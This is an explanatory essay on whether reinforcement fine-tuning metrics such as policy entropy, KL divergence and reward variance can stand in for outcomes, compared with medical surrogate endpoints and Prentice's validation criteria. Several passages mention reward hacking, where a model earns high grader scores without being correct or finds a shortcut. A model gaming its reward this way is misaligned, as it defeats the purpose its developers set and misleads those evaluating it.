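# When training metrics can stand in for outcomes in reinforcement fine-tuning: entropy, KL divergence and reward variance judged as surrogate endpoints

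## What do entropy, KL and reward variance measure, and what are they used to infer?

Reinforcement fine-tuning adapts a language model that has already been trained on a large body of text. Developers collect several of its answers to each prompt, score them, and adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a fixed rule, such as a check of the final number in a maths problem, or from a reward model, a second network trained to imitate people's judgements of quality. Developers use the method to improve reasoning, programming and conversational style.

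Finding out whether a run has made the model better is slow and expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the team behind the open model Olmo 3 continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors. Test scores also vary. When the team re-ran the same finished models on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, the scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. So teams also watch metrics that the training software can calculate at every step with almost no extra computation. Three of these are policy entropy (how spread out the model's choices are), KL divergence (how far the model has moved from where it started) and reward variance (how much the scores differ among answers to the same prompt).

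In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is an easy-to-take measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest, as blood pressure can for strokes. A measurement can correlate with an outcome and still be a poor guide to a treatment's effect, because the treatment may change the measurement without a matching change in the outcome. Training metrics carry the same risk. Even if entropy fell as accuracy rose in every run a team has logged, a new recipe that changes entropy might not improve accuracy, and might reduce it.

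### One step of training

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide boils the training loop down to "sample, grade, update". (OpenAI is winding down the platform that the guide describes, but the loop is the same elsewhere.) A common way of doing the update is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. "Policy" is the field's word for the model considered as a set of probabilities over what to write next. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 64 of them in the DeepSeekMath runs, and a scorer gives each answer a reward *r*. Each answer then receives an advantage:

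advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes every token (word or word fragment) of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. If two of the four answers were right, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If all four were right or all four were wrong, every reward would equal the mean, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

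Some teams leave out the division. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 402* only subtracts the mean, which gives 0.75 and −0.25 in the example, on the grounds that dividing produces outsized updates for prompts that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Lambert points out that leaving out the division gives less weight to a hard prompt on which one lucky attempt succeeded, even though that prompt may be the most useful one in the batch to learn from.

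There is also a brake on the update. Teams often take several learning steps on one batch of answers, and after the first step the model is no longer quite the model that wrote them. GRPO borrows its brake from an older algorithm, PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) set out in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. For each token the algorithm takes the ratio ρ of its new probability to its old one, and maximises

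min( ρ × advantage, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

where "clip" forces ρ into the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. For a token in a good answer, the incentive to raise its probability vanishes once ρ passes 1.2. For a token in a bad answer, the incentive to lower it vanishes once ρ drops below 0.8. A token that has moved the wrong way gets no such relief and still feels the full correction.

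Clipping restricts increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that with an upper limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 could rise to 1.08, so clipping doesn't limit it in practice. Yu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that this limited the model's exploration of unlikely tokens. When they raised the upper limit to 0.28, entropy increased.

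The original GRPO objective subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting model. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient, which is 0.04 in DeepSeekMath.

### The three numbers

**Policy entropy.** At each point in an answer the model assigns a probability *p* to every possible next token. The entropy at that point is

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy H is 1.39 (with natural logarithms). It falls to 0.94 if their probabilities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and to 0.17 if they are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The logged metric is the average of H over all the tokens the model generated, so very different answers can have similar values. A ten-token answer with nine forced tokens (H = 0) and one choice among four equally likely tokens averages 0.14, slightly less than an answer in which every token has the 0.97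 distribution.

**KL divergence.** Write π for the trained model's probabilities and π_ref for the starting model's. Then

KL = Σ π log(π / π_ref)

Suppose the starting model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL is 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.37. The web edition of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that KL is an average over the trained model's outputs, so software can estimate it by sampling answers from that model and comparing the two models' log probabilities on them.

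Suppose instead that the starting model gave the two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and training swapped them. Entropy is 0.33 both before and after, but KL is 1.76. Because a model can move far from its starting point without becoming more or less certain, some researchers read the two metrics together. *Predictable GRPO* (2026), which fits a closed-form mathematical model to training curves, classes rising KL with falling entropy as a "concentration" failure, and rising KL with stable entropy as benign. But "benign" there means that the curve-fitting still holds. In the swap above, entropy and KL would be the same whether the favoured token went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

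"KL" also refers to several different logged quantities. Fireworks AI's *RFT parameters reference* distinguishes between KL measured against the previous step's model, which should stay near zero, and KL measured against the starting model, which should rise gradually. Thinking Machines Lab logs a third, between the copy of the model that writes the answers and the copy that learns from them. Here KL means distance from the starting model unless stated otherwise. Many teams may never see this number, because Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used open-source library, sets the penalty coefficient to zero by default and logs KL only when the coefficient is nonzero.

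**Reward variance.** This is the average squared distance of the rewards from their mean, among answers to one prompt. For rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0 it is 0.1875. For 1, 1, 0, 0 it is 0.25, the most that right-or-wrong scoring allows, and for four identical rewards it is zero. In general, if the model solves a prompt with probability *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Software usually logs the square root, the standard deviation, or else the share of prompts on which every answer scored the same. (Hugging Face now computes its standard deviation over the whole batch, where an older version of its TRL documentation described an average within groups.)

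Reward variance alone cannot show whether a model usually solves a prompt or usually fails. A model that solves a prompt 10% of the time has the same reward variance, 0.09, as one that solves it 90% of the time.

### What teams want to know

Teams fine-tune a model to give it a target property, not to reach a particular entropy. People use entropy, KL divergence and reward variance to infer at least six such properties.

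The most obvious is held-out accuracy, meaning the share of correct answers on problems that training never touched. Close to it is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by drawing *n* answers per problem (they used 200), counting the *c* correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

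averaged over problems. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* answers from *n*, so the fraction is the chance that all *k* picks are wrong. With ten answers of which two are right, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. The gap can be large in practice: Codex, the model they were testing, solved 28.8% of problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

Entropy seems most plausible as a stand-in for pass@k, since a model with varied attempts has more chances to find a correct answer. Chen and colleagues found that for one mid-sized model the best sampling temperature (a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities when the model writes) was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. But they varied the temperature of a finished model, so their result doesn't show that a training recipe that leaves entropy higher will also leave pass@100 higher.

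When the training reward approximates a more trusted score, called the gold reward, teams care about the gold reward. They also care about retained skills, because a model that gets better at mathematics may get worse at other tasks. They want to know that the model is not reward hacking, i.e. earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. They also want the run to be stable, so that the model doesn't start producing gibberish partway through.

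Thinking Machines Lab's tutorial warns that a model that drifts too far from its starting point may hack the reward, lose general capabilities or produce repetitive output. KL, which measures this drift, is a single number standing in for three different problems. For example, a model could easily lose much of its French without hacking the reward.

### What the guides tell teams to watch

Some descriptions of these metrics cover only what they measure. *One Act, Many Masks* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes KL as accumulated deviation from the starting model and entropy as the diversity of the policy. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) draws conclusions about training from KL: moderate KL means that the agent is learning steadily, very high KL can cause divergence, and very low KL may slow learning down. Going from measurement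 to diagnosis requires an inference, which most practical guides make in passing.

The usual advice on entropy is to watch for a collapse. walkinglabs' *Training Metrics Glossary* says that high entropy early in training and low entropy late are both normal, but that a collapse too early often means premature convergence. AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* describes higher entropy as "more exploratory". Yu and colleagues recommend keeping entropy within a range, because very low entropy ends exploration and very high entropy tends to come with gibberish and repetition. They report that a slow upward trend helps performance. None of these sources gives numbers for the range, and it isn't obvious that the same numbers would suit different models.

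Fireworks AI treats a sudden, large rise in KL from the starting model as a possible sign of reward hacking or a badly set penalty, which call for different responses. The walkinglabs glossary also warns that "KL spikes often precede reward collapse", but the metric it lists there is the distance between successive versions of the model, not the distance from the starting model.

The guides disagree about whether a fall or a rise in reward variance is the warning sign. In *The post-training instrument cluster*, von Csefalvay (2026) calls the standard deviation of rewards within a group the most important metric for GRPO. He interprets a gradual decline towards zero as saturation and a sudden drop as a hint that the model has found a shortcut. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, written for image-generating models, also treats a fall in the average of this standard deviation as an early warning.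 AWS's *Monitoring RFT training* instead lists a significant increase in reward variance over time as concerning, and interprets it as instability.

Both worries could be reasonable if AWS means the spread across a whole batch and von Csefalvay means the spread within a group. The saturation reading has a further complication, because a model that has learned to solve every training prompt has zero reward variance, and so does a model that fails every one. Von Csefalvay's metric measures whether the model can still learn from these prompts, and a team could mistake that for a measure of how good the model is.

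The guides mostly agree that teams should prioritize outcomes when they can measure them. The walkinglabs glossary ranks validation accuracy first, and OpenAI names average reward on the training and validation sets as the metrics to watch. Reward on the training prompts is a weak substitute. Yu and colleagues found that its final value often had little correlation with accuracy on the validation set. AWS advises comparing training and validation rewards to catch overfitting, but the same page lists validation datasets as unsupported during training. With training reward unreliable and validation data sometimes unavailable, people understandably turn to entropy.

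### Four uses, and the evidence each one needs

"Is entropy a good metric?" has no answer until someone specifies the job.

**Raising an alarm** only requires a metric to change before something goes wrong and stay steady otherwise. It doesn't matter whether the metric causes the failure. The evidence is a tally over many runs of how many failures the alarm caught, how many healthy runs it interrupted, and how much warning it gave. Von Csefalvay's sample code prints a warning when reward standard deviation falls below 0.05, and verl-omni suggests concern when more than half the prompts have no variance. Thinking Machines Lab's *RL Hyperparameters* page describes training as stable while the KL between the copy of the model that generates text and the copy being trained stays under 0.01, but that figure comes from the lab's own experience, not a tally. An alarm also has to work better than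 the alternatives. Lambert recommends running a fixed set of benchmarks that healthy fine-tuning barely changes, such as the general-knowledge test MMLU, because a badly broken setup can lower their scores by 10 to 20 points.

To pick the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through a run), a team needs a metric that ranks the checkpoints of that run correctly, at least near the top. A metric that falls steadily can't do this unless the team knows the value at which quality peaks. OpenAI keeps the three checkpoints with the highest average validation reward. This makes more sense than using training reward, because each step trains on different prompts and so the training averages aren't comparable. But the same grader produces both scores. OpenAI warns that a model may learn to get high marks from the grader without being correct, and the rule would then keep the three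 checkpoints that best exploit the grader.

**Comparing recipes.** A team changes the algorithm, the data or the reward, and uses the metric to judge the change without running the full evaluation. This use is the closest to a drug trial and needs the strongest evidence, because the difference in the metric has to predict the difference in the target property across many such changes. Training curves from unchanged recipes can't establish that. Two of the changes in DAPO show how the prediction can fail. Widening the upper clip limit raised entropy, and the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 36 to 38. Averaging the loss over tokens instead of over whole answers limited a rise in entropy that Yu and colleagues considered unhealthy, and the score rose from 41 to 42. A team that ranked recipes by entropy would have misjudged one of these changes, since accuracy rose both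 times while entropy moved in opposite directions, although the gains are small and may be partly noise.

Training can also hold a metric at a chosen value. Schulman and colleagues described a rule that doubles the penalty on KL between successive versions of the model when that KL exceeds 1.5 times its target, and halves the penalty when KL falls below the target divided by 1.5. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar method for entropy, adjusting a bonus to keep entropy above a set floor. A fixed bonus is hard to set because, according to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a large one makes entropy shoot up and a small one has no effect.

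To justify controlling a metric, an experiment must set it to different values and measure the target property at each one. Reaching the chosen value shows only that the controller works. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues' best KL-controlled version scored 0.74 on a normalised scale, against 0.82 for simple clipping. The Skywork team dropped its KL penalty after finding that it held back performance late in training.

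Using a metric for control also makes it unreliable for the other three jobs. If software holds entropy at a floor, a steady entropy reading is no longer evidence about the model. Reward variance has the same problem in DAPO, where the software keeps sampling and discards every prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong. That filter brought the largest gain of any single change on the list, from 42 to 50 on AIME. It also keeps the share of zero-variance prompts in the training batch at zero, however little the model has left to learn. Estimating how much is left requires counting the discarded prompts.

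## How have surrogate endpoints misled medicine, and when have they worked?

Patients want treatments that help them feel better, function better or live longer. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming call these outcomes patient-centred in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* Trials that measure them need many patients, long follow-up and a lot of money. A cholesterol trial is much cheaper, because cholesterol responds to a drug within weeks and every patient has a reading, while only a small share will have a heart attack in a given year. Doctors and regulators have therefore often judged drugs by surrogates such as cholesterol. In several cases, researchers later ran trials large enough to count deaths or fractures and found that a drug with an excellent effect on the surrogate did nothing for patients or harmed them.

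### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so.

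The design favoured the drugs, because everyone in the main trial had already shown a large improvement in the surrogate. According to 2 Minute Medicine, a site that summarises trials for doctors, the investigators first gave the drugs openly and looked for patients whose arrhythmia fell by 80–90%. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported from the final analysis that, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs suppressed, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Nonfatal problems such as fainting and further heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a doctor following the survivors would have had little warning. The investigators could not say how the drugs had caused the extra deaths.

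### How a surrogate can fail

The statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets set out the standard explanations in 1996. DeMets's lecture slides, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, reproduce their diagrams, which show the routes from a disease and its treatment to the surrogate and the patient's outcome.

The surrogate may not cause the outcome. Extra heartbeats could be a sign of a badly scarred heart without causing the patient's death, and suppressing them would then leave the risk of death unchanged.

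The surrogate may also lie on only one of several paths by which the disease causes harm. If a drug blocks one of three such paths, the surrogate on that path will improve a lot while the patient improves only a little, or not noticeably.

A drug may also affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. If that effect is helpful, researchers who look only at the surrogate will discard a good drug. A side effect unrelated to the disease can also kill people while the surrogate improves. All of these failures violate a condition that the statistician Ross Prentice formalised in 1989, which requires the surrogate to capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome.

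A surrogate that is off the causal path, or on only one of several paths, can explain why a drug is useless, but not by itself why a drug more than doubles the death rate. CAST therefore belongs with the cases where a drug did harm through a route that bypassed the surrogate, although the extra heartbeats may well have been off the causal path too.

### Torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol

People with low HDL, the "good" cholesterol, have more heart attacks. NEJM Journal Watch noted that this is true even of patients whose LDL, the harmful kind, is already low because they take a statin. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. In theory, it should have prevented heart attacks that statins did not.

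In *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*, Barter, Caulfield and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 15,067 patients to torcetrapib plus a statin or to the statin alone. After a year, HDL had risen 72.1% and LDL had fallen 24.9% in the torcetrapib group, so both surrogates had improved. But patients on torcetrapib died at a rate 58% higher than those on the statin alone (hazard ratio 1.58, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19), and their rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher. The trial was meant to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but ended after a median of 550 days, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

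A harmful bypass is again the best explanation, and here there are several possible mechanisms. Torcetrapib raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, lowered potassium and raised aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to salt. The rise in blood pressure does not appear to explain the deaths, since the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with a larger rise in systolic pressure had lower mortality than those with a smaller one. Aldosterone remains a candidate, because Barter and colleagues found a higher risk of death among the treated patients whose potassium fell most. They also could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

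HDL may also not be on the causal path at all. Dalcetrapib, a later drug that also acts on CETP but has little effect on blood pressure, raised HDL by roughly a third in a trial of nearly 16,000 patients but did not reduce cardiovascular events. If torcetrapib's side effects had been the only problem, a drug with fewer side effects should have helped.

### Intensive glucose lowering

HbA1c (glycated haemoglobin) reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. In observational studies, each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with an 18% higher risk of cardiovascular events and a 12–14% higher risk of death. Guidelines already recommended near-normal levels for some patients with type 2 diabetes when the Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) Study Group (2008) published *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*. The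 trial tested a near-normal target in 10,251 people at high cardiovascular risk. Half had a target below 6.0%, and the other half had a target of 7.0–7.9%.

The intensive group reached a median of 6.4%, against 7.5% in the standard group. If the observational figures had held in the trial, that 1.1-point gap would have meant about 12% fewer deaths. Instead, 257 people died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, a 22% higher rate. The investigators estimated one extra death for every 95 people treated for three and a half years, and they stopped the intensive treatment 17 months early.

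In ACCORD, nonfatal heart attacks were less common under intensive treatment (3.6% of patients against 4.6%), but deaths from cardiovascular causes were more common (2.6% against 1.8%). The trial's main outcome combined these two with nonfatal strokes and showed no significant difference. Lower blood sugar may therefore have brought some of the expected benefit while something else about the treatment killed patients, which makes ACCORD another harmful bypass.

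Nobody has identified how intensive treatment increased deaths. Episodes of low blood sugar that needed medical help were three times as frequent in the intensive group, but the reviewers classed only one death in each group as probably related to low blood sugar. The intensive group also took more drugs in more combinations, gained more weight and had a faster fall in blood sugar, and the trial could not separate the effects of these differences. A later analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch summarised, found the excess risk only among intensively treated patients whose average HbA1c stayed above about 7%. This comparison isn't randomised, and people whose blood sugar resists treatment may be sicker to begin with. But it shows how patients with lower HbA1c can live longer than others on the same treatment even when the treatment shortens life overall, a pattern that statisticians call the surrogate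 paradox.

HbA1c can be a good surrogate for some outcomes. DeMets describes an earlier trial of tight glucose control in 1,441 people with diabetes, followed for an average of six years. Tight control reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery. But the early trend in microaneurysms, tiny deformities of the blood vessels in the retina, was unfavourable, so judging the trial by them at that point would have made a helpful treatment look harmful. Blood sugar predicted the benefit to the eyes in this trial but failed to predict deaths in another, so it makes little sense to call a surrogate valid without naming the outcome.

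### Fluoride and bone density

Women lose bone after menopause, which makes their bones break more easily. Fluoride stimulates bone formation. One of the trials on DeMets's list gave 202 women with osteoporosis calcium plus either sodium fluoride or a placebo, and followed them for four years.

Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35%, a huge increase. The women on fluoride nevertheless had 163 new vertebral fractures, against 136 on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. They also had 72 fractures elsewhere in the body, against 24 on placebo, a difference that was probably not due to chance. *Fluoride for treating postmenopausal osteoporosis* (Haguenauer, Shea and colleagues, 2000) pooled the trials and found much the same. Fluoride increased bone density in the spine without reducing vertebral fractures, and higher doses led to more fractures elsewhere.

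Bone strength depends on more than density. Fluoride thickened the spongy bone that makes up most of the spine, but the new bone may have been weaker than normal bone. In the shaft of the forearm, where the bone is mostly hard and compact, density fell by 4%. Fluoride is the clearest of the five cases in which the surrogate lies on only one of several paths to the outcome. Through the other paths, the drug appears to have done harm that a scan of the spine could not have revealed.

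### Bevacizumab and progression-free survival

Progression-free survival is the time until a cancer grows or the patient dies. Cancer researchers like it because they can measure it sooner than overall survival, and because treatments given after the cancer grows don't affect it. Growing tumours kill people, so delaying growth seems almost certain to delay death.

Bevacizumab (Avastin) hinders tumours from growing new blood vessels. In *Paclitaxel plus bevacizumab versus paclitaxel alone for metastatic breast cancer*, Miller, Wang and colleagues (2007) randomly assigned 722 patients to the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. Adding bevacizumab doubled median progression-free survival, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

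The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the drug for breast cancer on the basis of that result in February 2008, although its advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval. It required further trials to verify the benefit. In the memo *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010), the head of the FDA's cancer office recommended reversing the decision. The two follow-up trials had also found longer progression-free survival, but the median gains were 0.9 months in one trial, and 1.2 and 2.9 months in the two parts of the other. No trial in breast cancer showed a significant gain in overall survival. Bevacizumab caused serious side effects, and between 0.8% and 1.2% of patients in the breast cancer trials died of them.

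Two things had gone wrong. One was chance error in measuring the surrogate itself. The first trial stopped early, with 65% of its planned events, and Pazdur suggests that its estimate was a "random high". The other was the surrogate's link to patients' lives. About 80% of the recorded progressions rested on tumour measurements, mainly from scans, and most patients entered the trials with few or no symptoms, so slower growth on a scan did not demonstrably make them feel better either. This best fits Fleming and DeMets's explanation that the surrogate lies on only one of several paths by which a disease affects patients. Bevacizumab slowed one measurable part of the disease for some months, but either the benefit was too small to show up in survival or the side effects cancelled it.

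The trials could have missed a small survival gain from bevacizumab. Regulators with access to much the same data disagreed about the drug. *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval* (Karst, 2011) reports that the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, withdrew the approval in November 2011. The European Medicines Agency dropped the combination with another chemotherapy drug, docetaxel, but kept the one with paclitaxel because it judged that this combination convincingly prolonged progression-free survival without harming overall survival. The European agency came closer to treating progression-free survival as a benefit in its own right, while the FDA treated it as a stand-in.

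### Surrogates that earned trust

Blood pressure has the strongest record. Ettehad and colleagues (2016) pooled 123 trials with more than 600,000 participants and found that each 10 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure cut major cardiovascular events by about a fifth and deaths by about an eighth. Some of the drugs tested make the kidneys pass more salt and water, while others relax the arteries or slow the heart, so they probably don't all share some other effect that prevents strokes. This is much better evidence than a correlation between high blood pressure and strokes, which is the kind of evidence HDL had.

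Even so, drugs that lower blood pressure by similar amounts can differ in how well they prevent disease. In a trial of more than 24,000 patients, doxazosin lowered blood pressure nearly as well as an older diuretic, but patients on it developed heart failure at about twice the rate.

HIV researchers started with a weaker surrogate, the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. DeMets describes a trial that compared two drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients who could not tolerate the standard treatment. After two months the drugs' effects on CD4 count differed by 20 cells, which was statistically clear. Yet 157 patients on ddI and 152 on ddC developed AIDS or died, with somewhat more deaths on ddI (100 against 88).

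Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was a better surrogate. It reflects the cause of the disease more directly, since the virus drives the disease and the drugs work by stopping it from multiplying. Researchers also checked it against clinical outcomes. In a 1997 trial of 1,156 patients, adding the drug indinavir to two older ones suppressed the virus much further, and the share of patients who developed AIDS or died fell from 11% to 6%. The FDA now grants full approval to HIV drugs based on viral load. Viral load doesn't measure a drug's toxicity, so trials have to track that separately.

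In colon cancer, unlike with bevacizumab, a similar-sounding surrogate tracked survival well. Disease-free survival is the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, after surgery has removed all visible tumour. Sargent and colleagues (2005) used individual records of 20,898 patients from 18 trials of chemotherapy after surgery to compare each treatment's effect on disease-free survival at three years with its effect on overall survival at five. Treatments that did more to prevent recurrence also did more to extend life, and the relation across trials, summarised by a trial-level R-squared, was strong. Effects on survival tended to be somewhat smaller than effects on recurrence, so a marginal gain in the surrogate might mean no gain in survival.

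A plausible reason this surrogate worked where progression-free survival failed is that, for most of these patients, recurrence marked the change from a cancer that surgery might have cured to one that would kill them. Metastatic breast cancer is already incurable, so progression on a scan does not mark such a change.

But the 18 colon cancer trials all tested chemotherapy built around one drug, fluorouracil. DeMets warns that a surrogate that worked for one drug may fail for a closely related one, or for a different class of drugs. Blood pressure has been tested as a surrogate across many drugs and drug classes. Disease-free survival in colon cancer had been tested more narrowly, so the evidence for it might not apply to a drug that worked by a new mechanism.

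### How often do approvals on a surrogate hold up?

The FDA made the bevacizumab decision under accelerated approval, a program it created in 1992. The program lets the agency approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, but the company must then run a confirmatory trial. The FDA deliberately set this standard lower than the one blood pressure meets, accepting some mistakes in return for speed.

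Liu and colleagues (2024) followed 46 cancer approvals that the FDA had granted under the scheme between 2013 and 2017, each for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, 10 had left the market for that use, and 7 were still undecided. The FDA converted more approvals than had shown a benefit to patients, partly because it often accepts a second surrogate, such as progression-free survival, as confirmation of the first. The conversion rate therefore makes the surrogates look better than they are. The 43% figure makes them look worse than they are if some of the other drugs do help patients but their trials were too small or too short to show it.

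Withdrawals of accelerated approvals have become much more common. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) counts 31 cancer drugs and nine drugs for other diseases that have lost an accelerated approval. Of the cancer drugs, 25 have lost theirs since 2020. The count includes both drugs that failed their confirmatory trials and drugs whose makers gave up on finishing one. It also depends on how hard the FDA is pressing companies, so the rise since 2020 doesn't mean that surrogates have become less reliable.

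The pressure has a legal basis in a December 2022 law, which lets the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval and gives it a faster procedure for withdrawing approvals. Between 2023 and 2025 the agency issued draft guidance on how it intends to apply the law. Starting the trial before approval matters because patients are reluctant to risk getting a placebo in a trial once their doctor can prescribe the drug.

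Regulators are also accepting new ways of measuring surrogates. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* that the FDA has accepted AIM-MASH, software that reads liver biopsies, for use in trials of drugs for a severe form of fatty liver disease. They argue that software which automates the reading of an existing endpoint can be a valid surrogate for that endpoint if it reads accurately. Using it in a trial makes scores more consistent from one biopsy to the next. Finding out whether a drug that improves the biopsy also prevents liver failure still requires counting the patients whose livers fail.

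## What must be true within one experiment for a surrogate to be valid?

Statisticians have tried to work out what a trial that measures both the surrogate and the outcome must show before researchers can safely rely on the surrogate alone in the next trial.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, gave the strict definition that most later work starts from. A measurement is a surrogate for an outcome if a test of the null hypothesis that a treatment doesn't change the measurement is also a valid test of the null hypothesis that the treatment doesn't change the outcome. Such a surrogate shows whether a treatment affects the outcome, but not necessarily how much.

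Like DeMets, Prentice thought a surrogate's validity depends on the treatments being compared. He thought blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol.

### Prentice's criteria

Let T stand for the treatment (1 for the new one, 0 for the standard one), S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write Prentice's criteria as four conditions:

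- The treatment changes the outcome: P(Y | T) ≠ P(Y).
- The treatment changes the surrogate: P(S | T) ≠ P(S).
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
- Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome: P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The last condition matters most. Suppose that 30% of people with high blood pressure have a stroke and 10% of people with normal pressure do, whichever drug they take. A drug that cuts the share with high pressure from 60% to 20% will then cut the stroke rate from 22% to 14%. A drug that doesn't change that share will leave the stroke rate at 22%, because it can affect strokes only through blood pressure. The drugs in CAST violated this condition.

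To infer a change in Y from a change in S, we must also assume that gains and losses in Y across the levels of S don't cancel out. Buyse and Molenberghs describe a hypothetical trial whose surrogate has three levels, with a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of the outcome. The standard treatment puts 10%, 60% and 30% of patients at those levels, and the new treatment puts 30%, 20% and 50% there. The surrogate changes a lot, but 56% of patients in each group have the outcome. Prentice excluded cases of exact cancellation and thought this would usually be harmless. The exclusion may matter more for policy entropy, because very low and very high values are both bad signs. A training change that moved some runs away from one extreme and pushed others to the opposite one could change entropy a lot while barely changing average accuracy.

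Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the last condition is to meet. His colleagues wanted to judge screening programmes by counting diagnoses of advanced cancer, which would be faster than counting deaths. Their definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that women without the diagnosis run almost no risk of dying of breast cancer. Otherwise screening could save lives among them without changing the surrogate. The definition also has to be narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk whether or not they went for screening. Broadening it to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

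Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many surrogates would qualify. He cited a large trial that reduced blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take years to help and may never fully undo earlier damage.

### Why passing the test proves little

A researcher can check the last condition by estimating the treatment's effect on the outcome with and without adjusting for the surrogate. If the adjusted effect is still statistically significant, the surrogate doesn't capture all of the treatment's effect. A nonsignificant adjusted effect is much less informative, because it doesn't show that the surrogate captures the whole effect.

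Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, applied this test to a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 men. Of the men on placebo, 8.8% had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 6.9% of those on the drug. On the log-odds scale, the drug's effect was −0.261, with a standard error of 0.122. Adjusting for the men's cholesterol after one year reduced the effect to −0.131, with a standard error of 0.134. Cholesterol passed the test because the adjusted effect was no longer statistically significant, although the best estimate was that measured cholesterol did not explain half of the drug's benefit. A smaller trial would have made passing easier because its standard errors would have been larger.

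Freedman and colleagues therefore proposed estimating how much of the effect the surrogate accounts for:

proportion explained = 1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

For cholesterol this is 1 − 0.131/0.261, or 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 591%.

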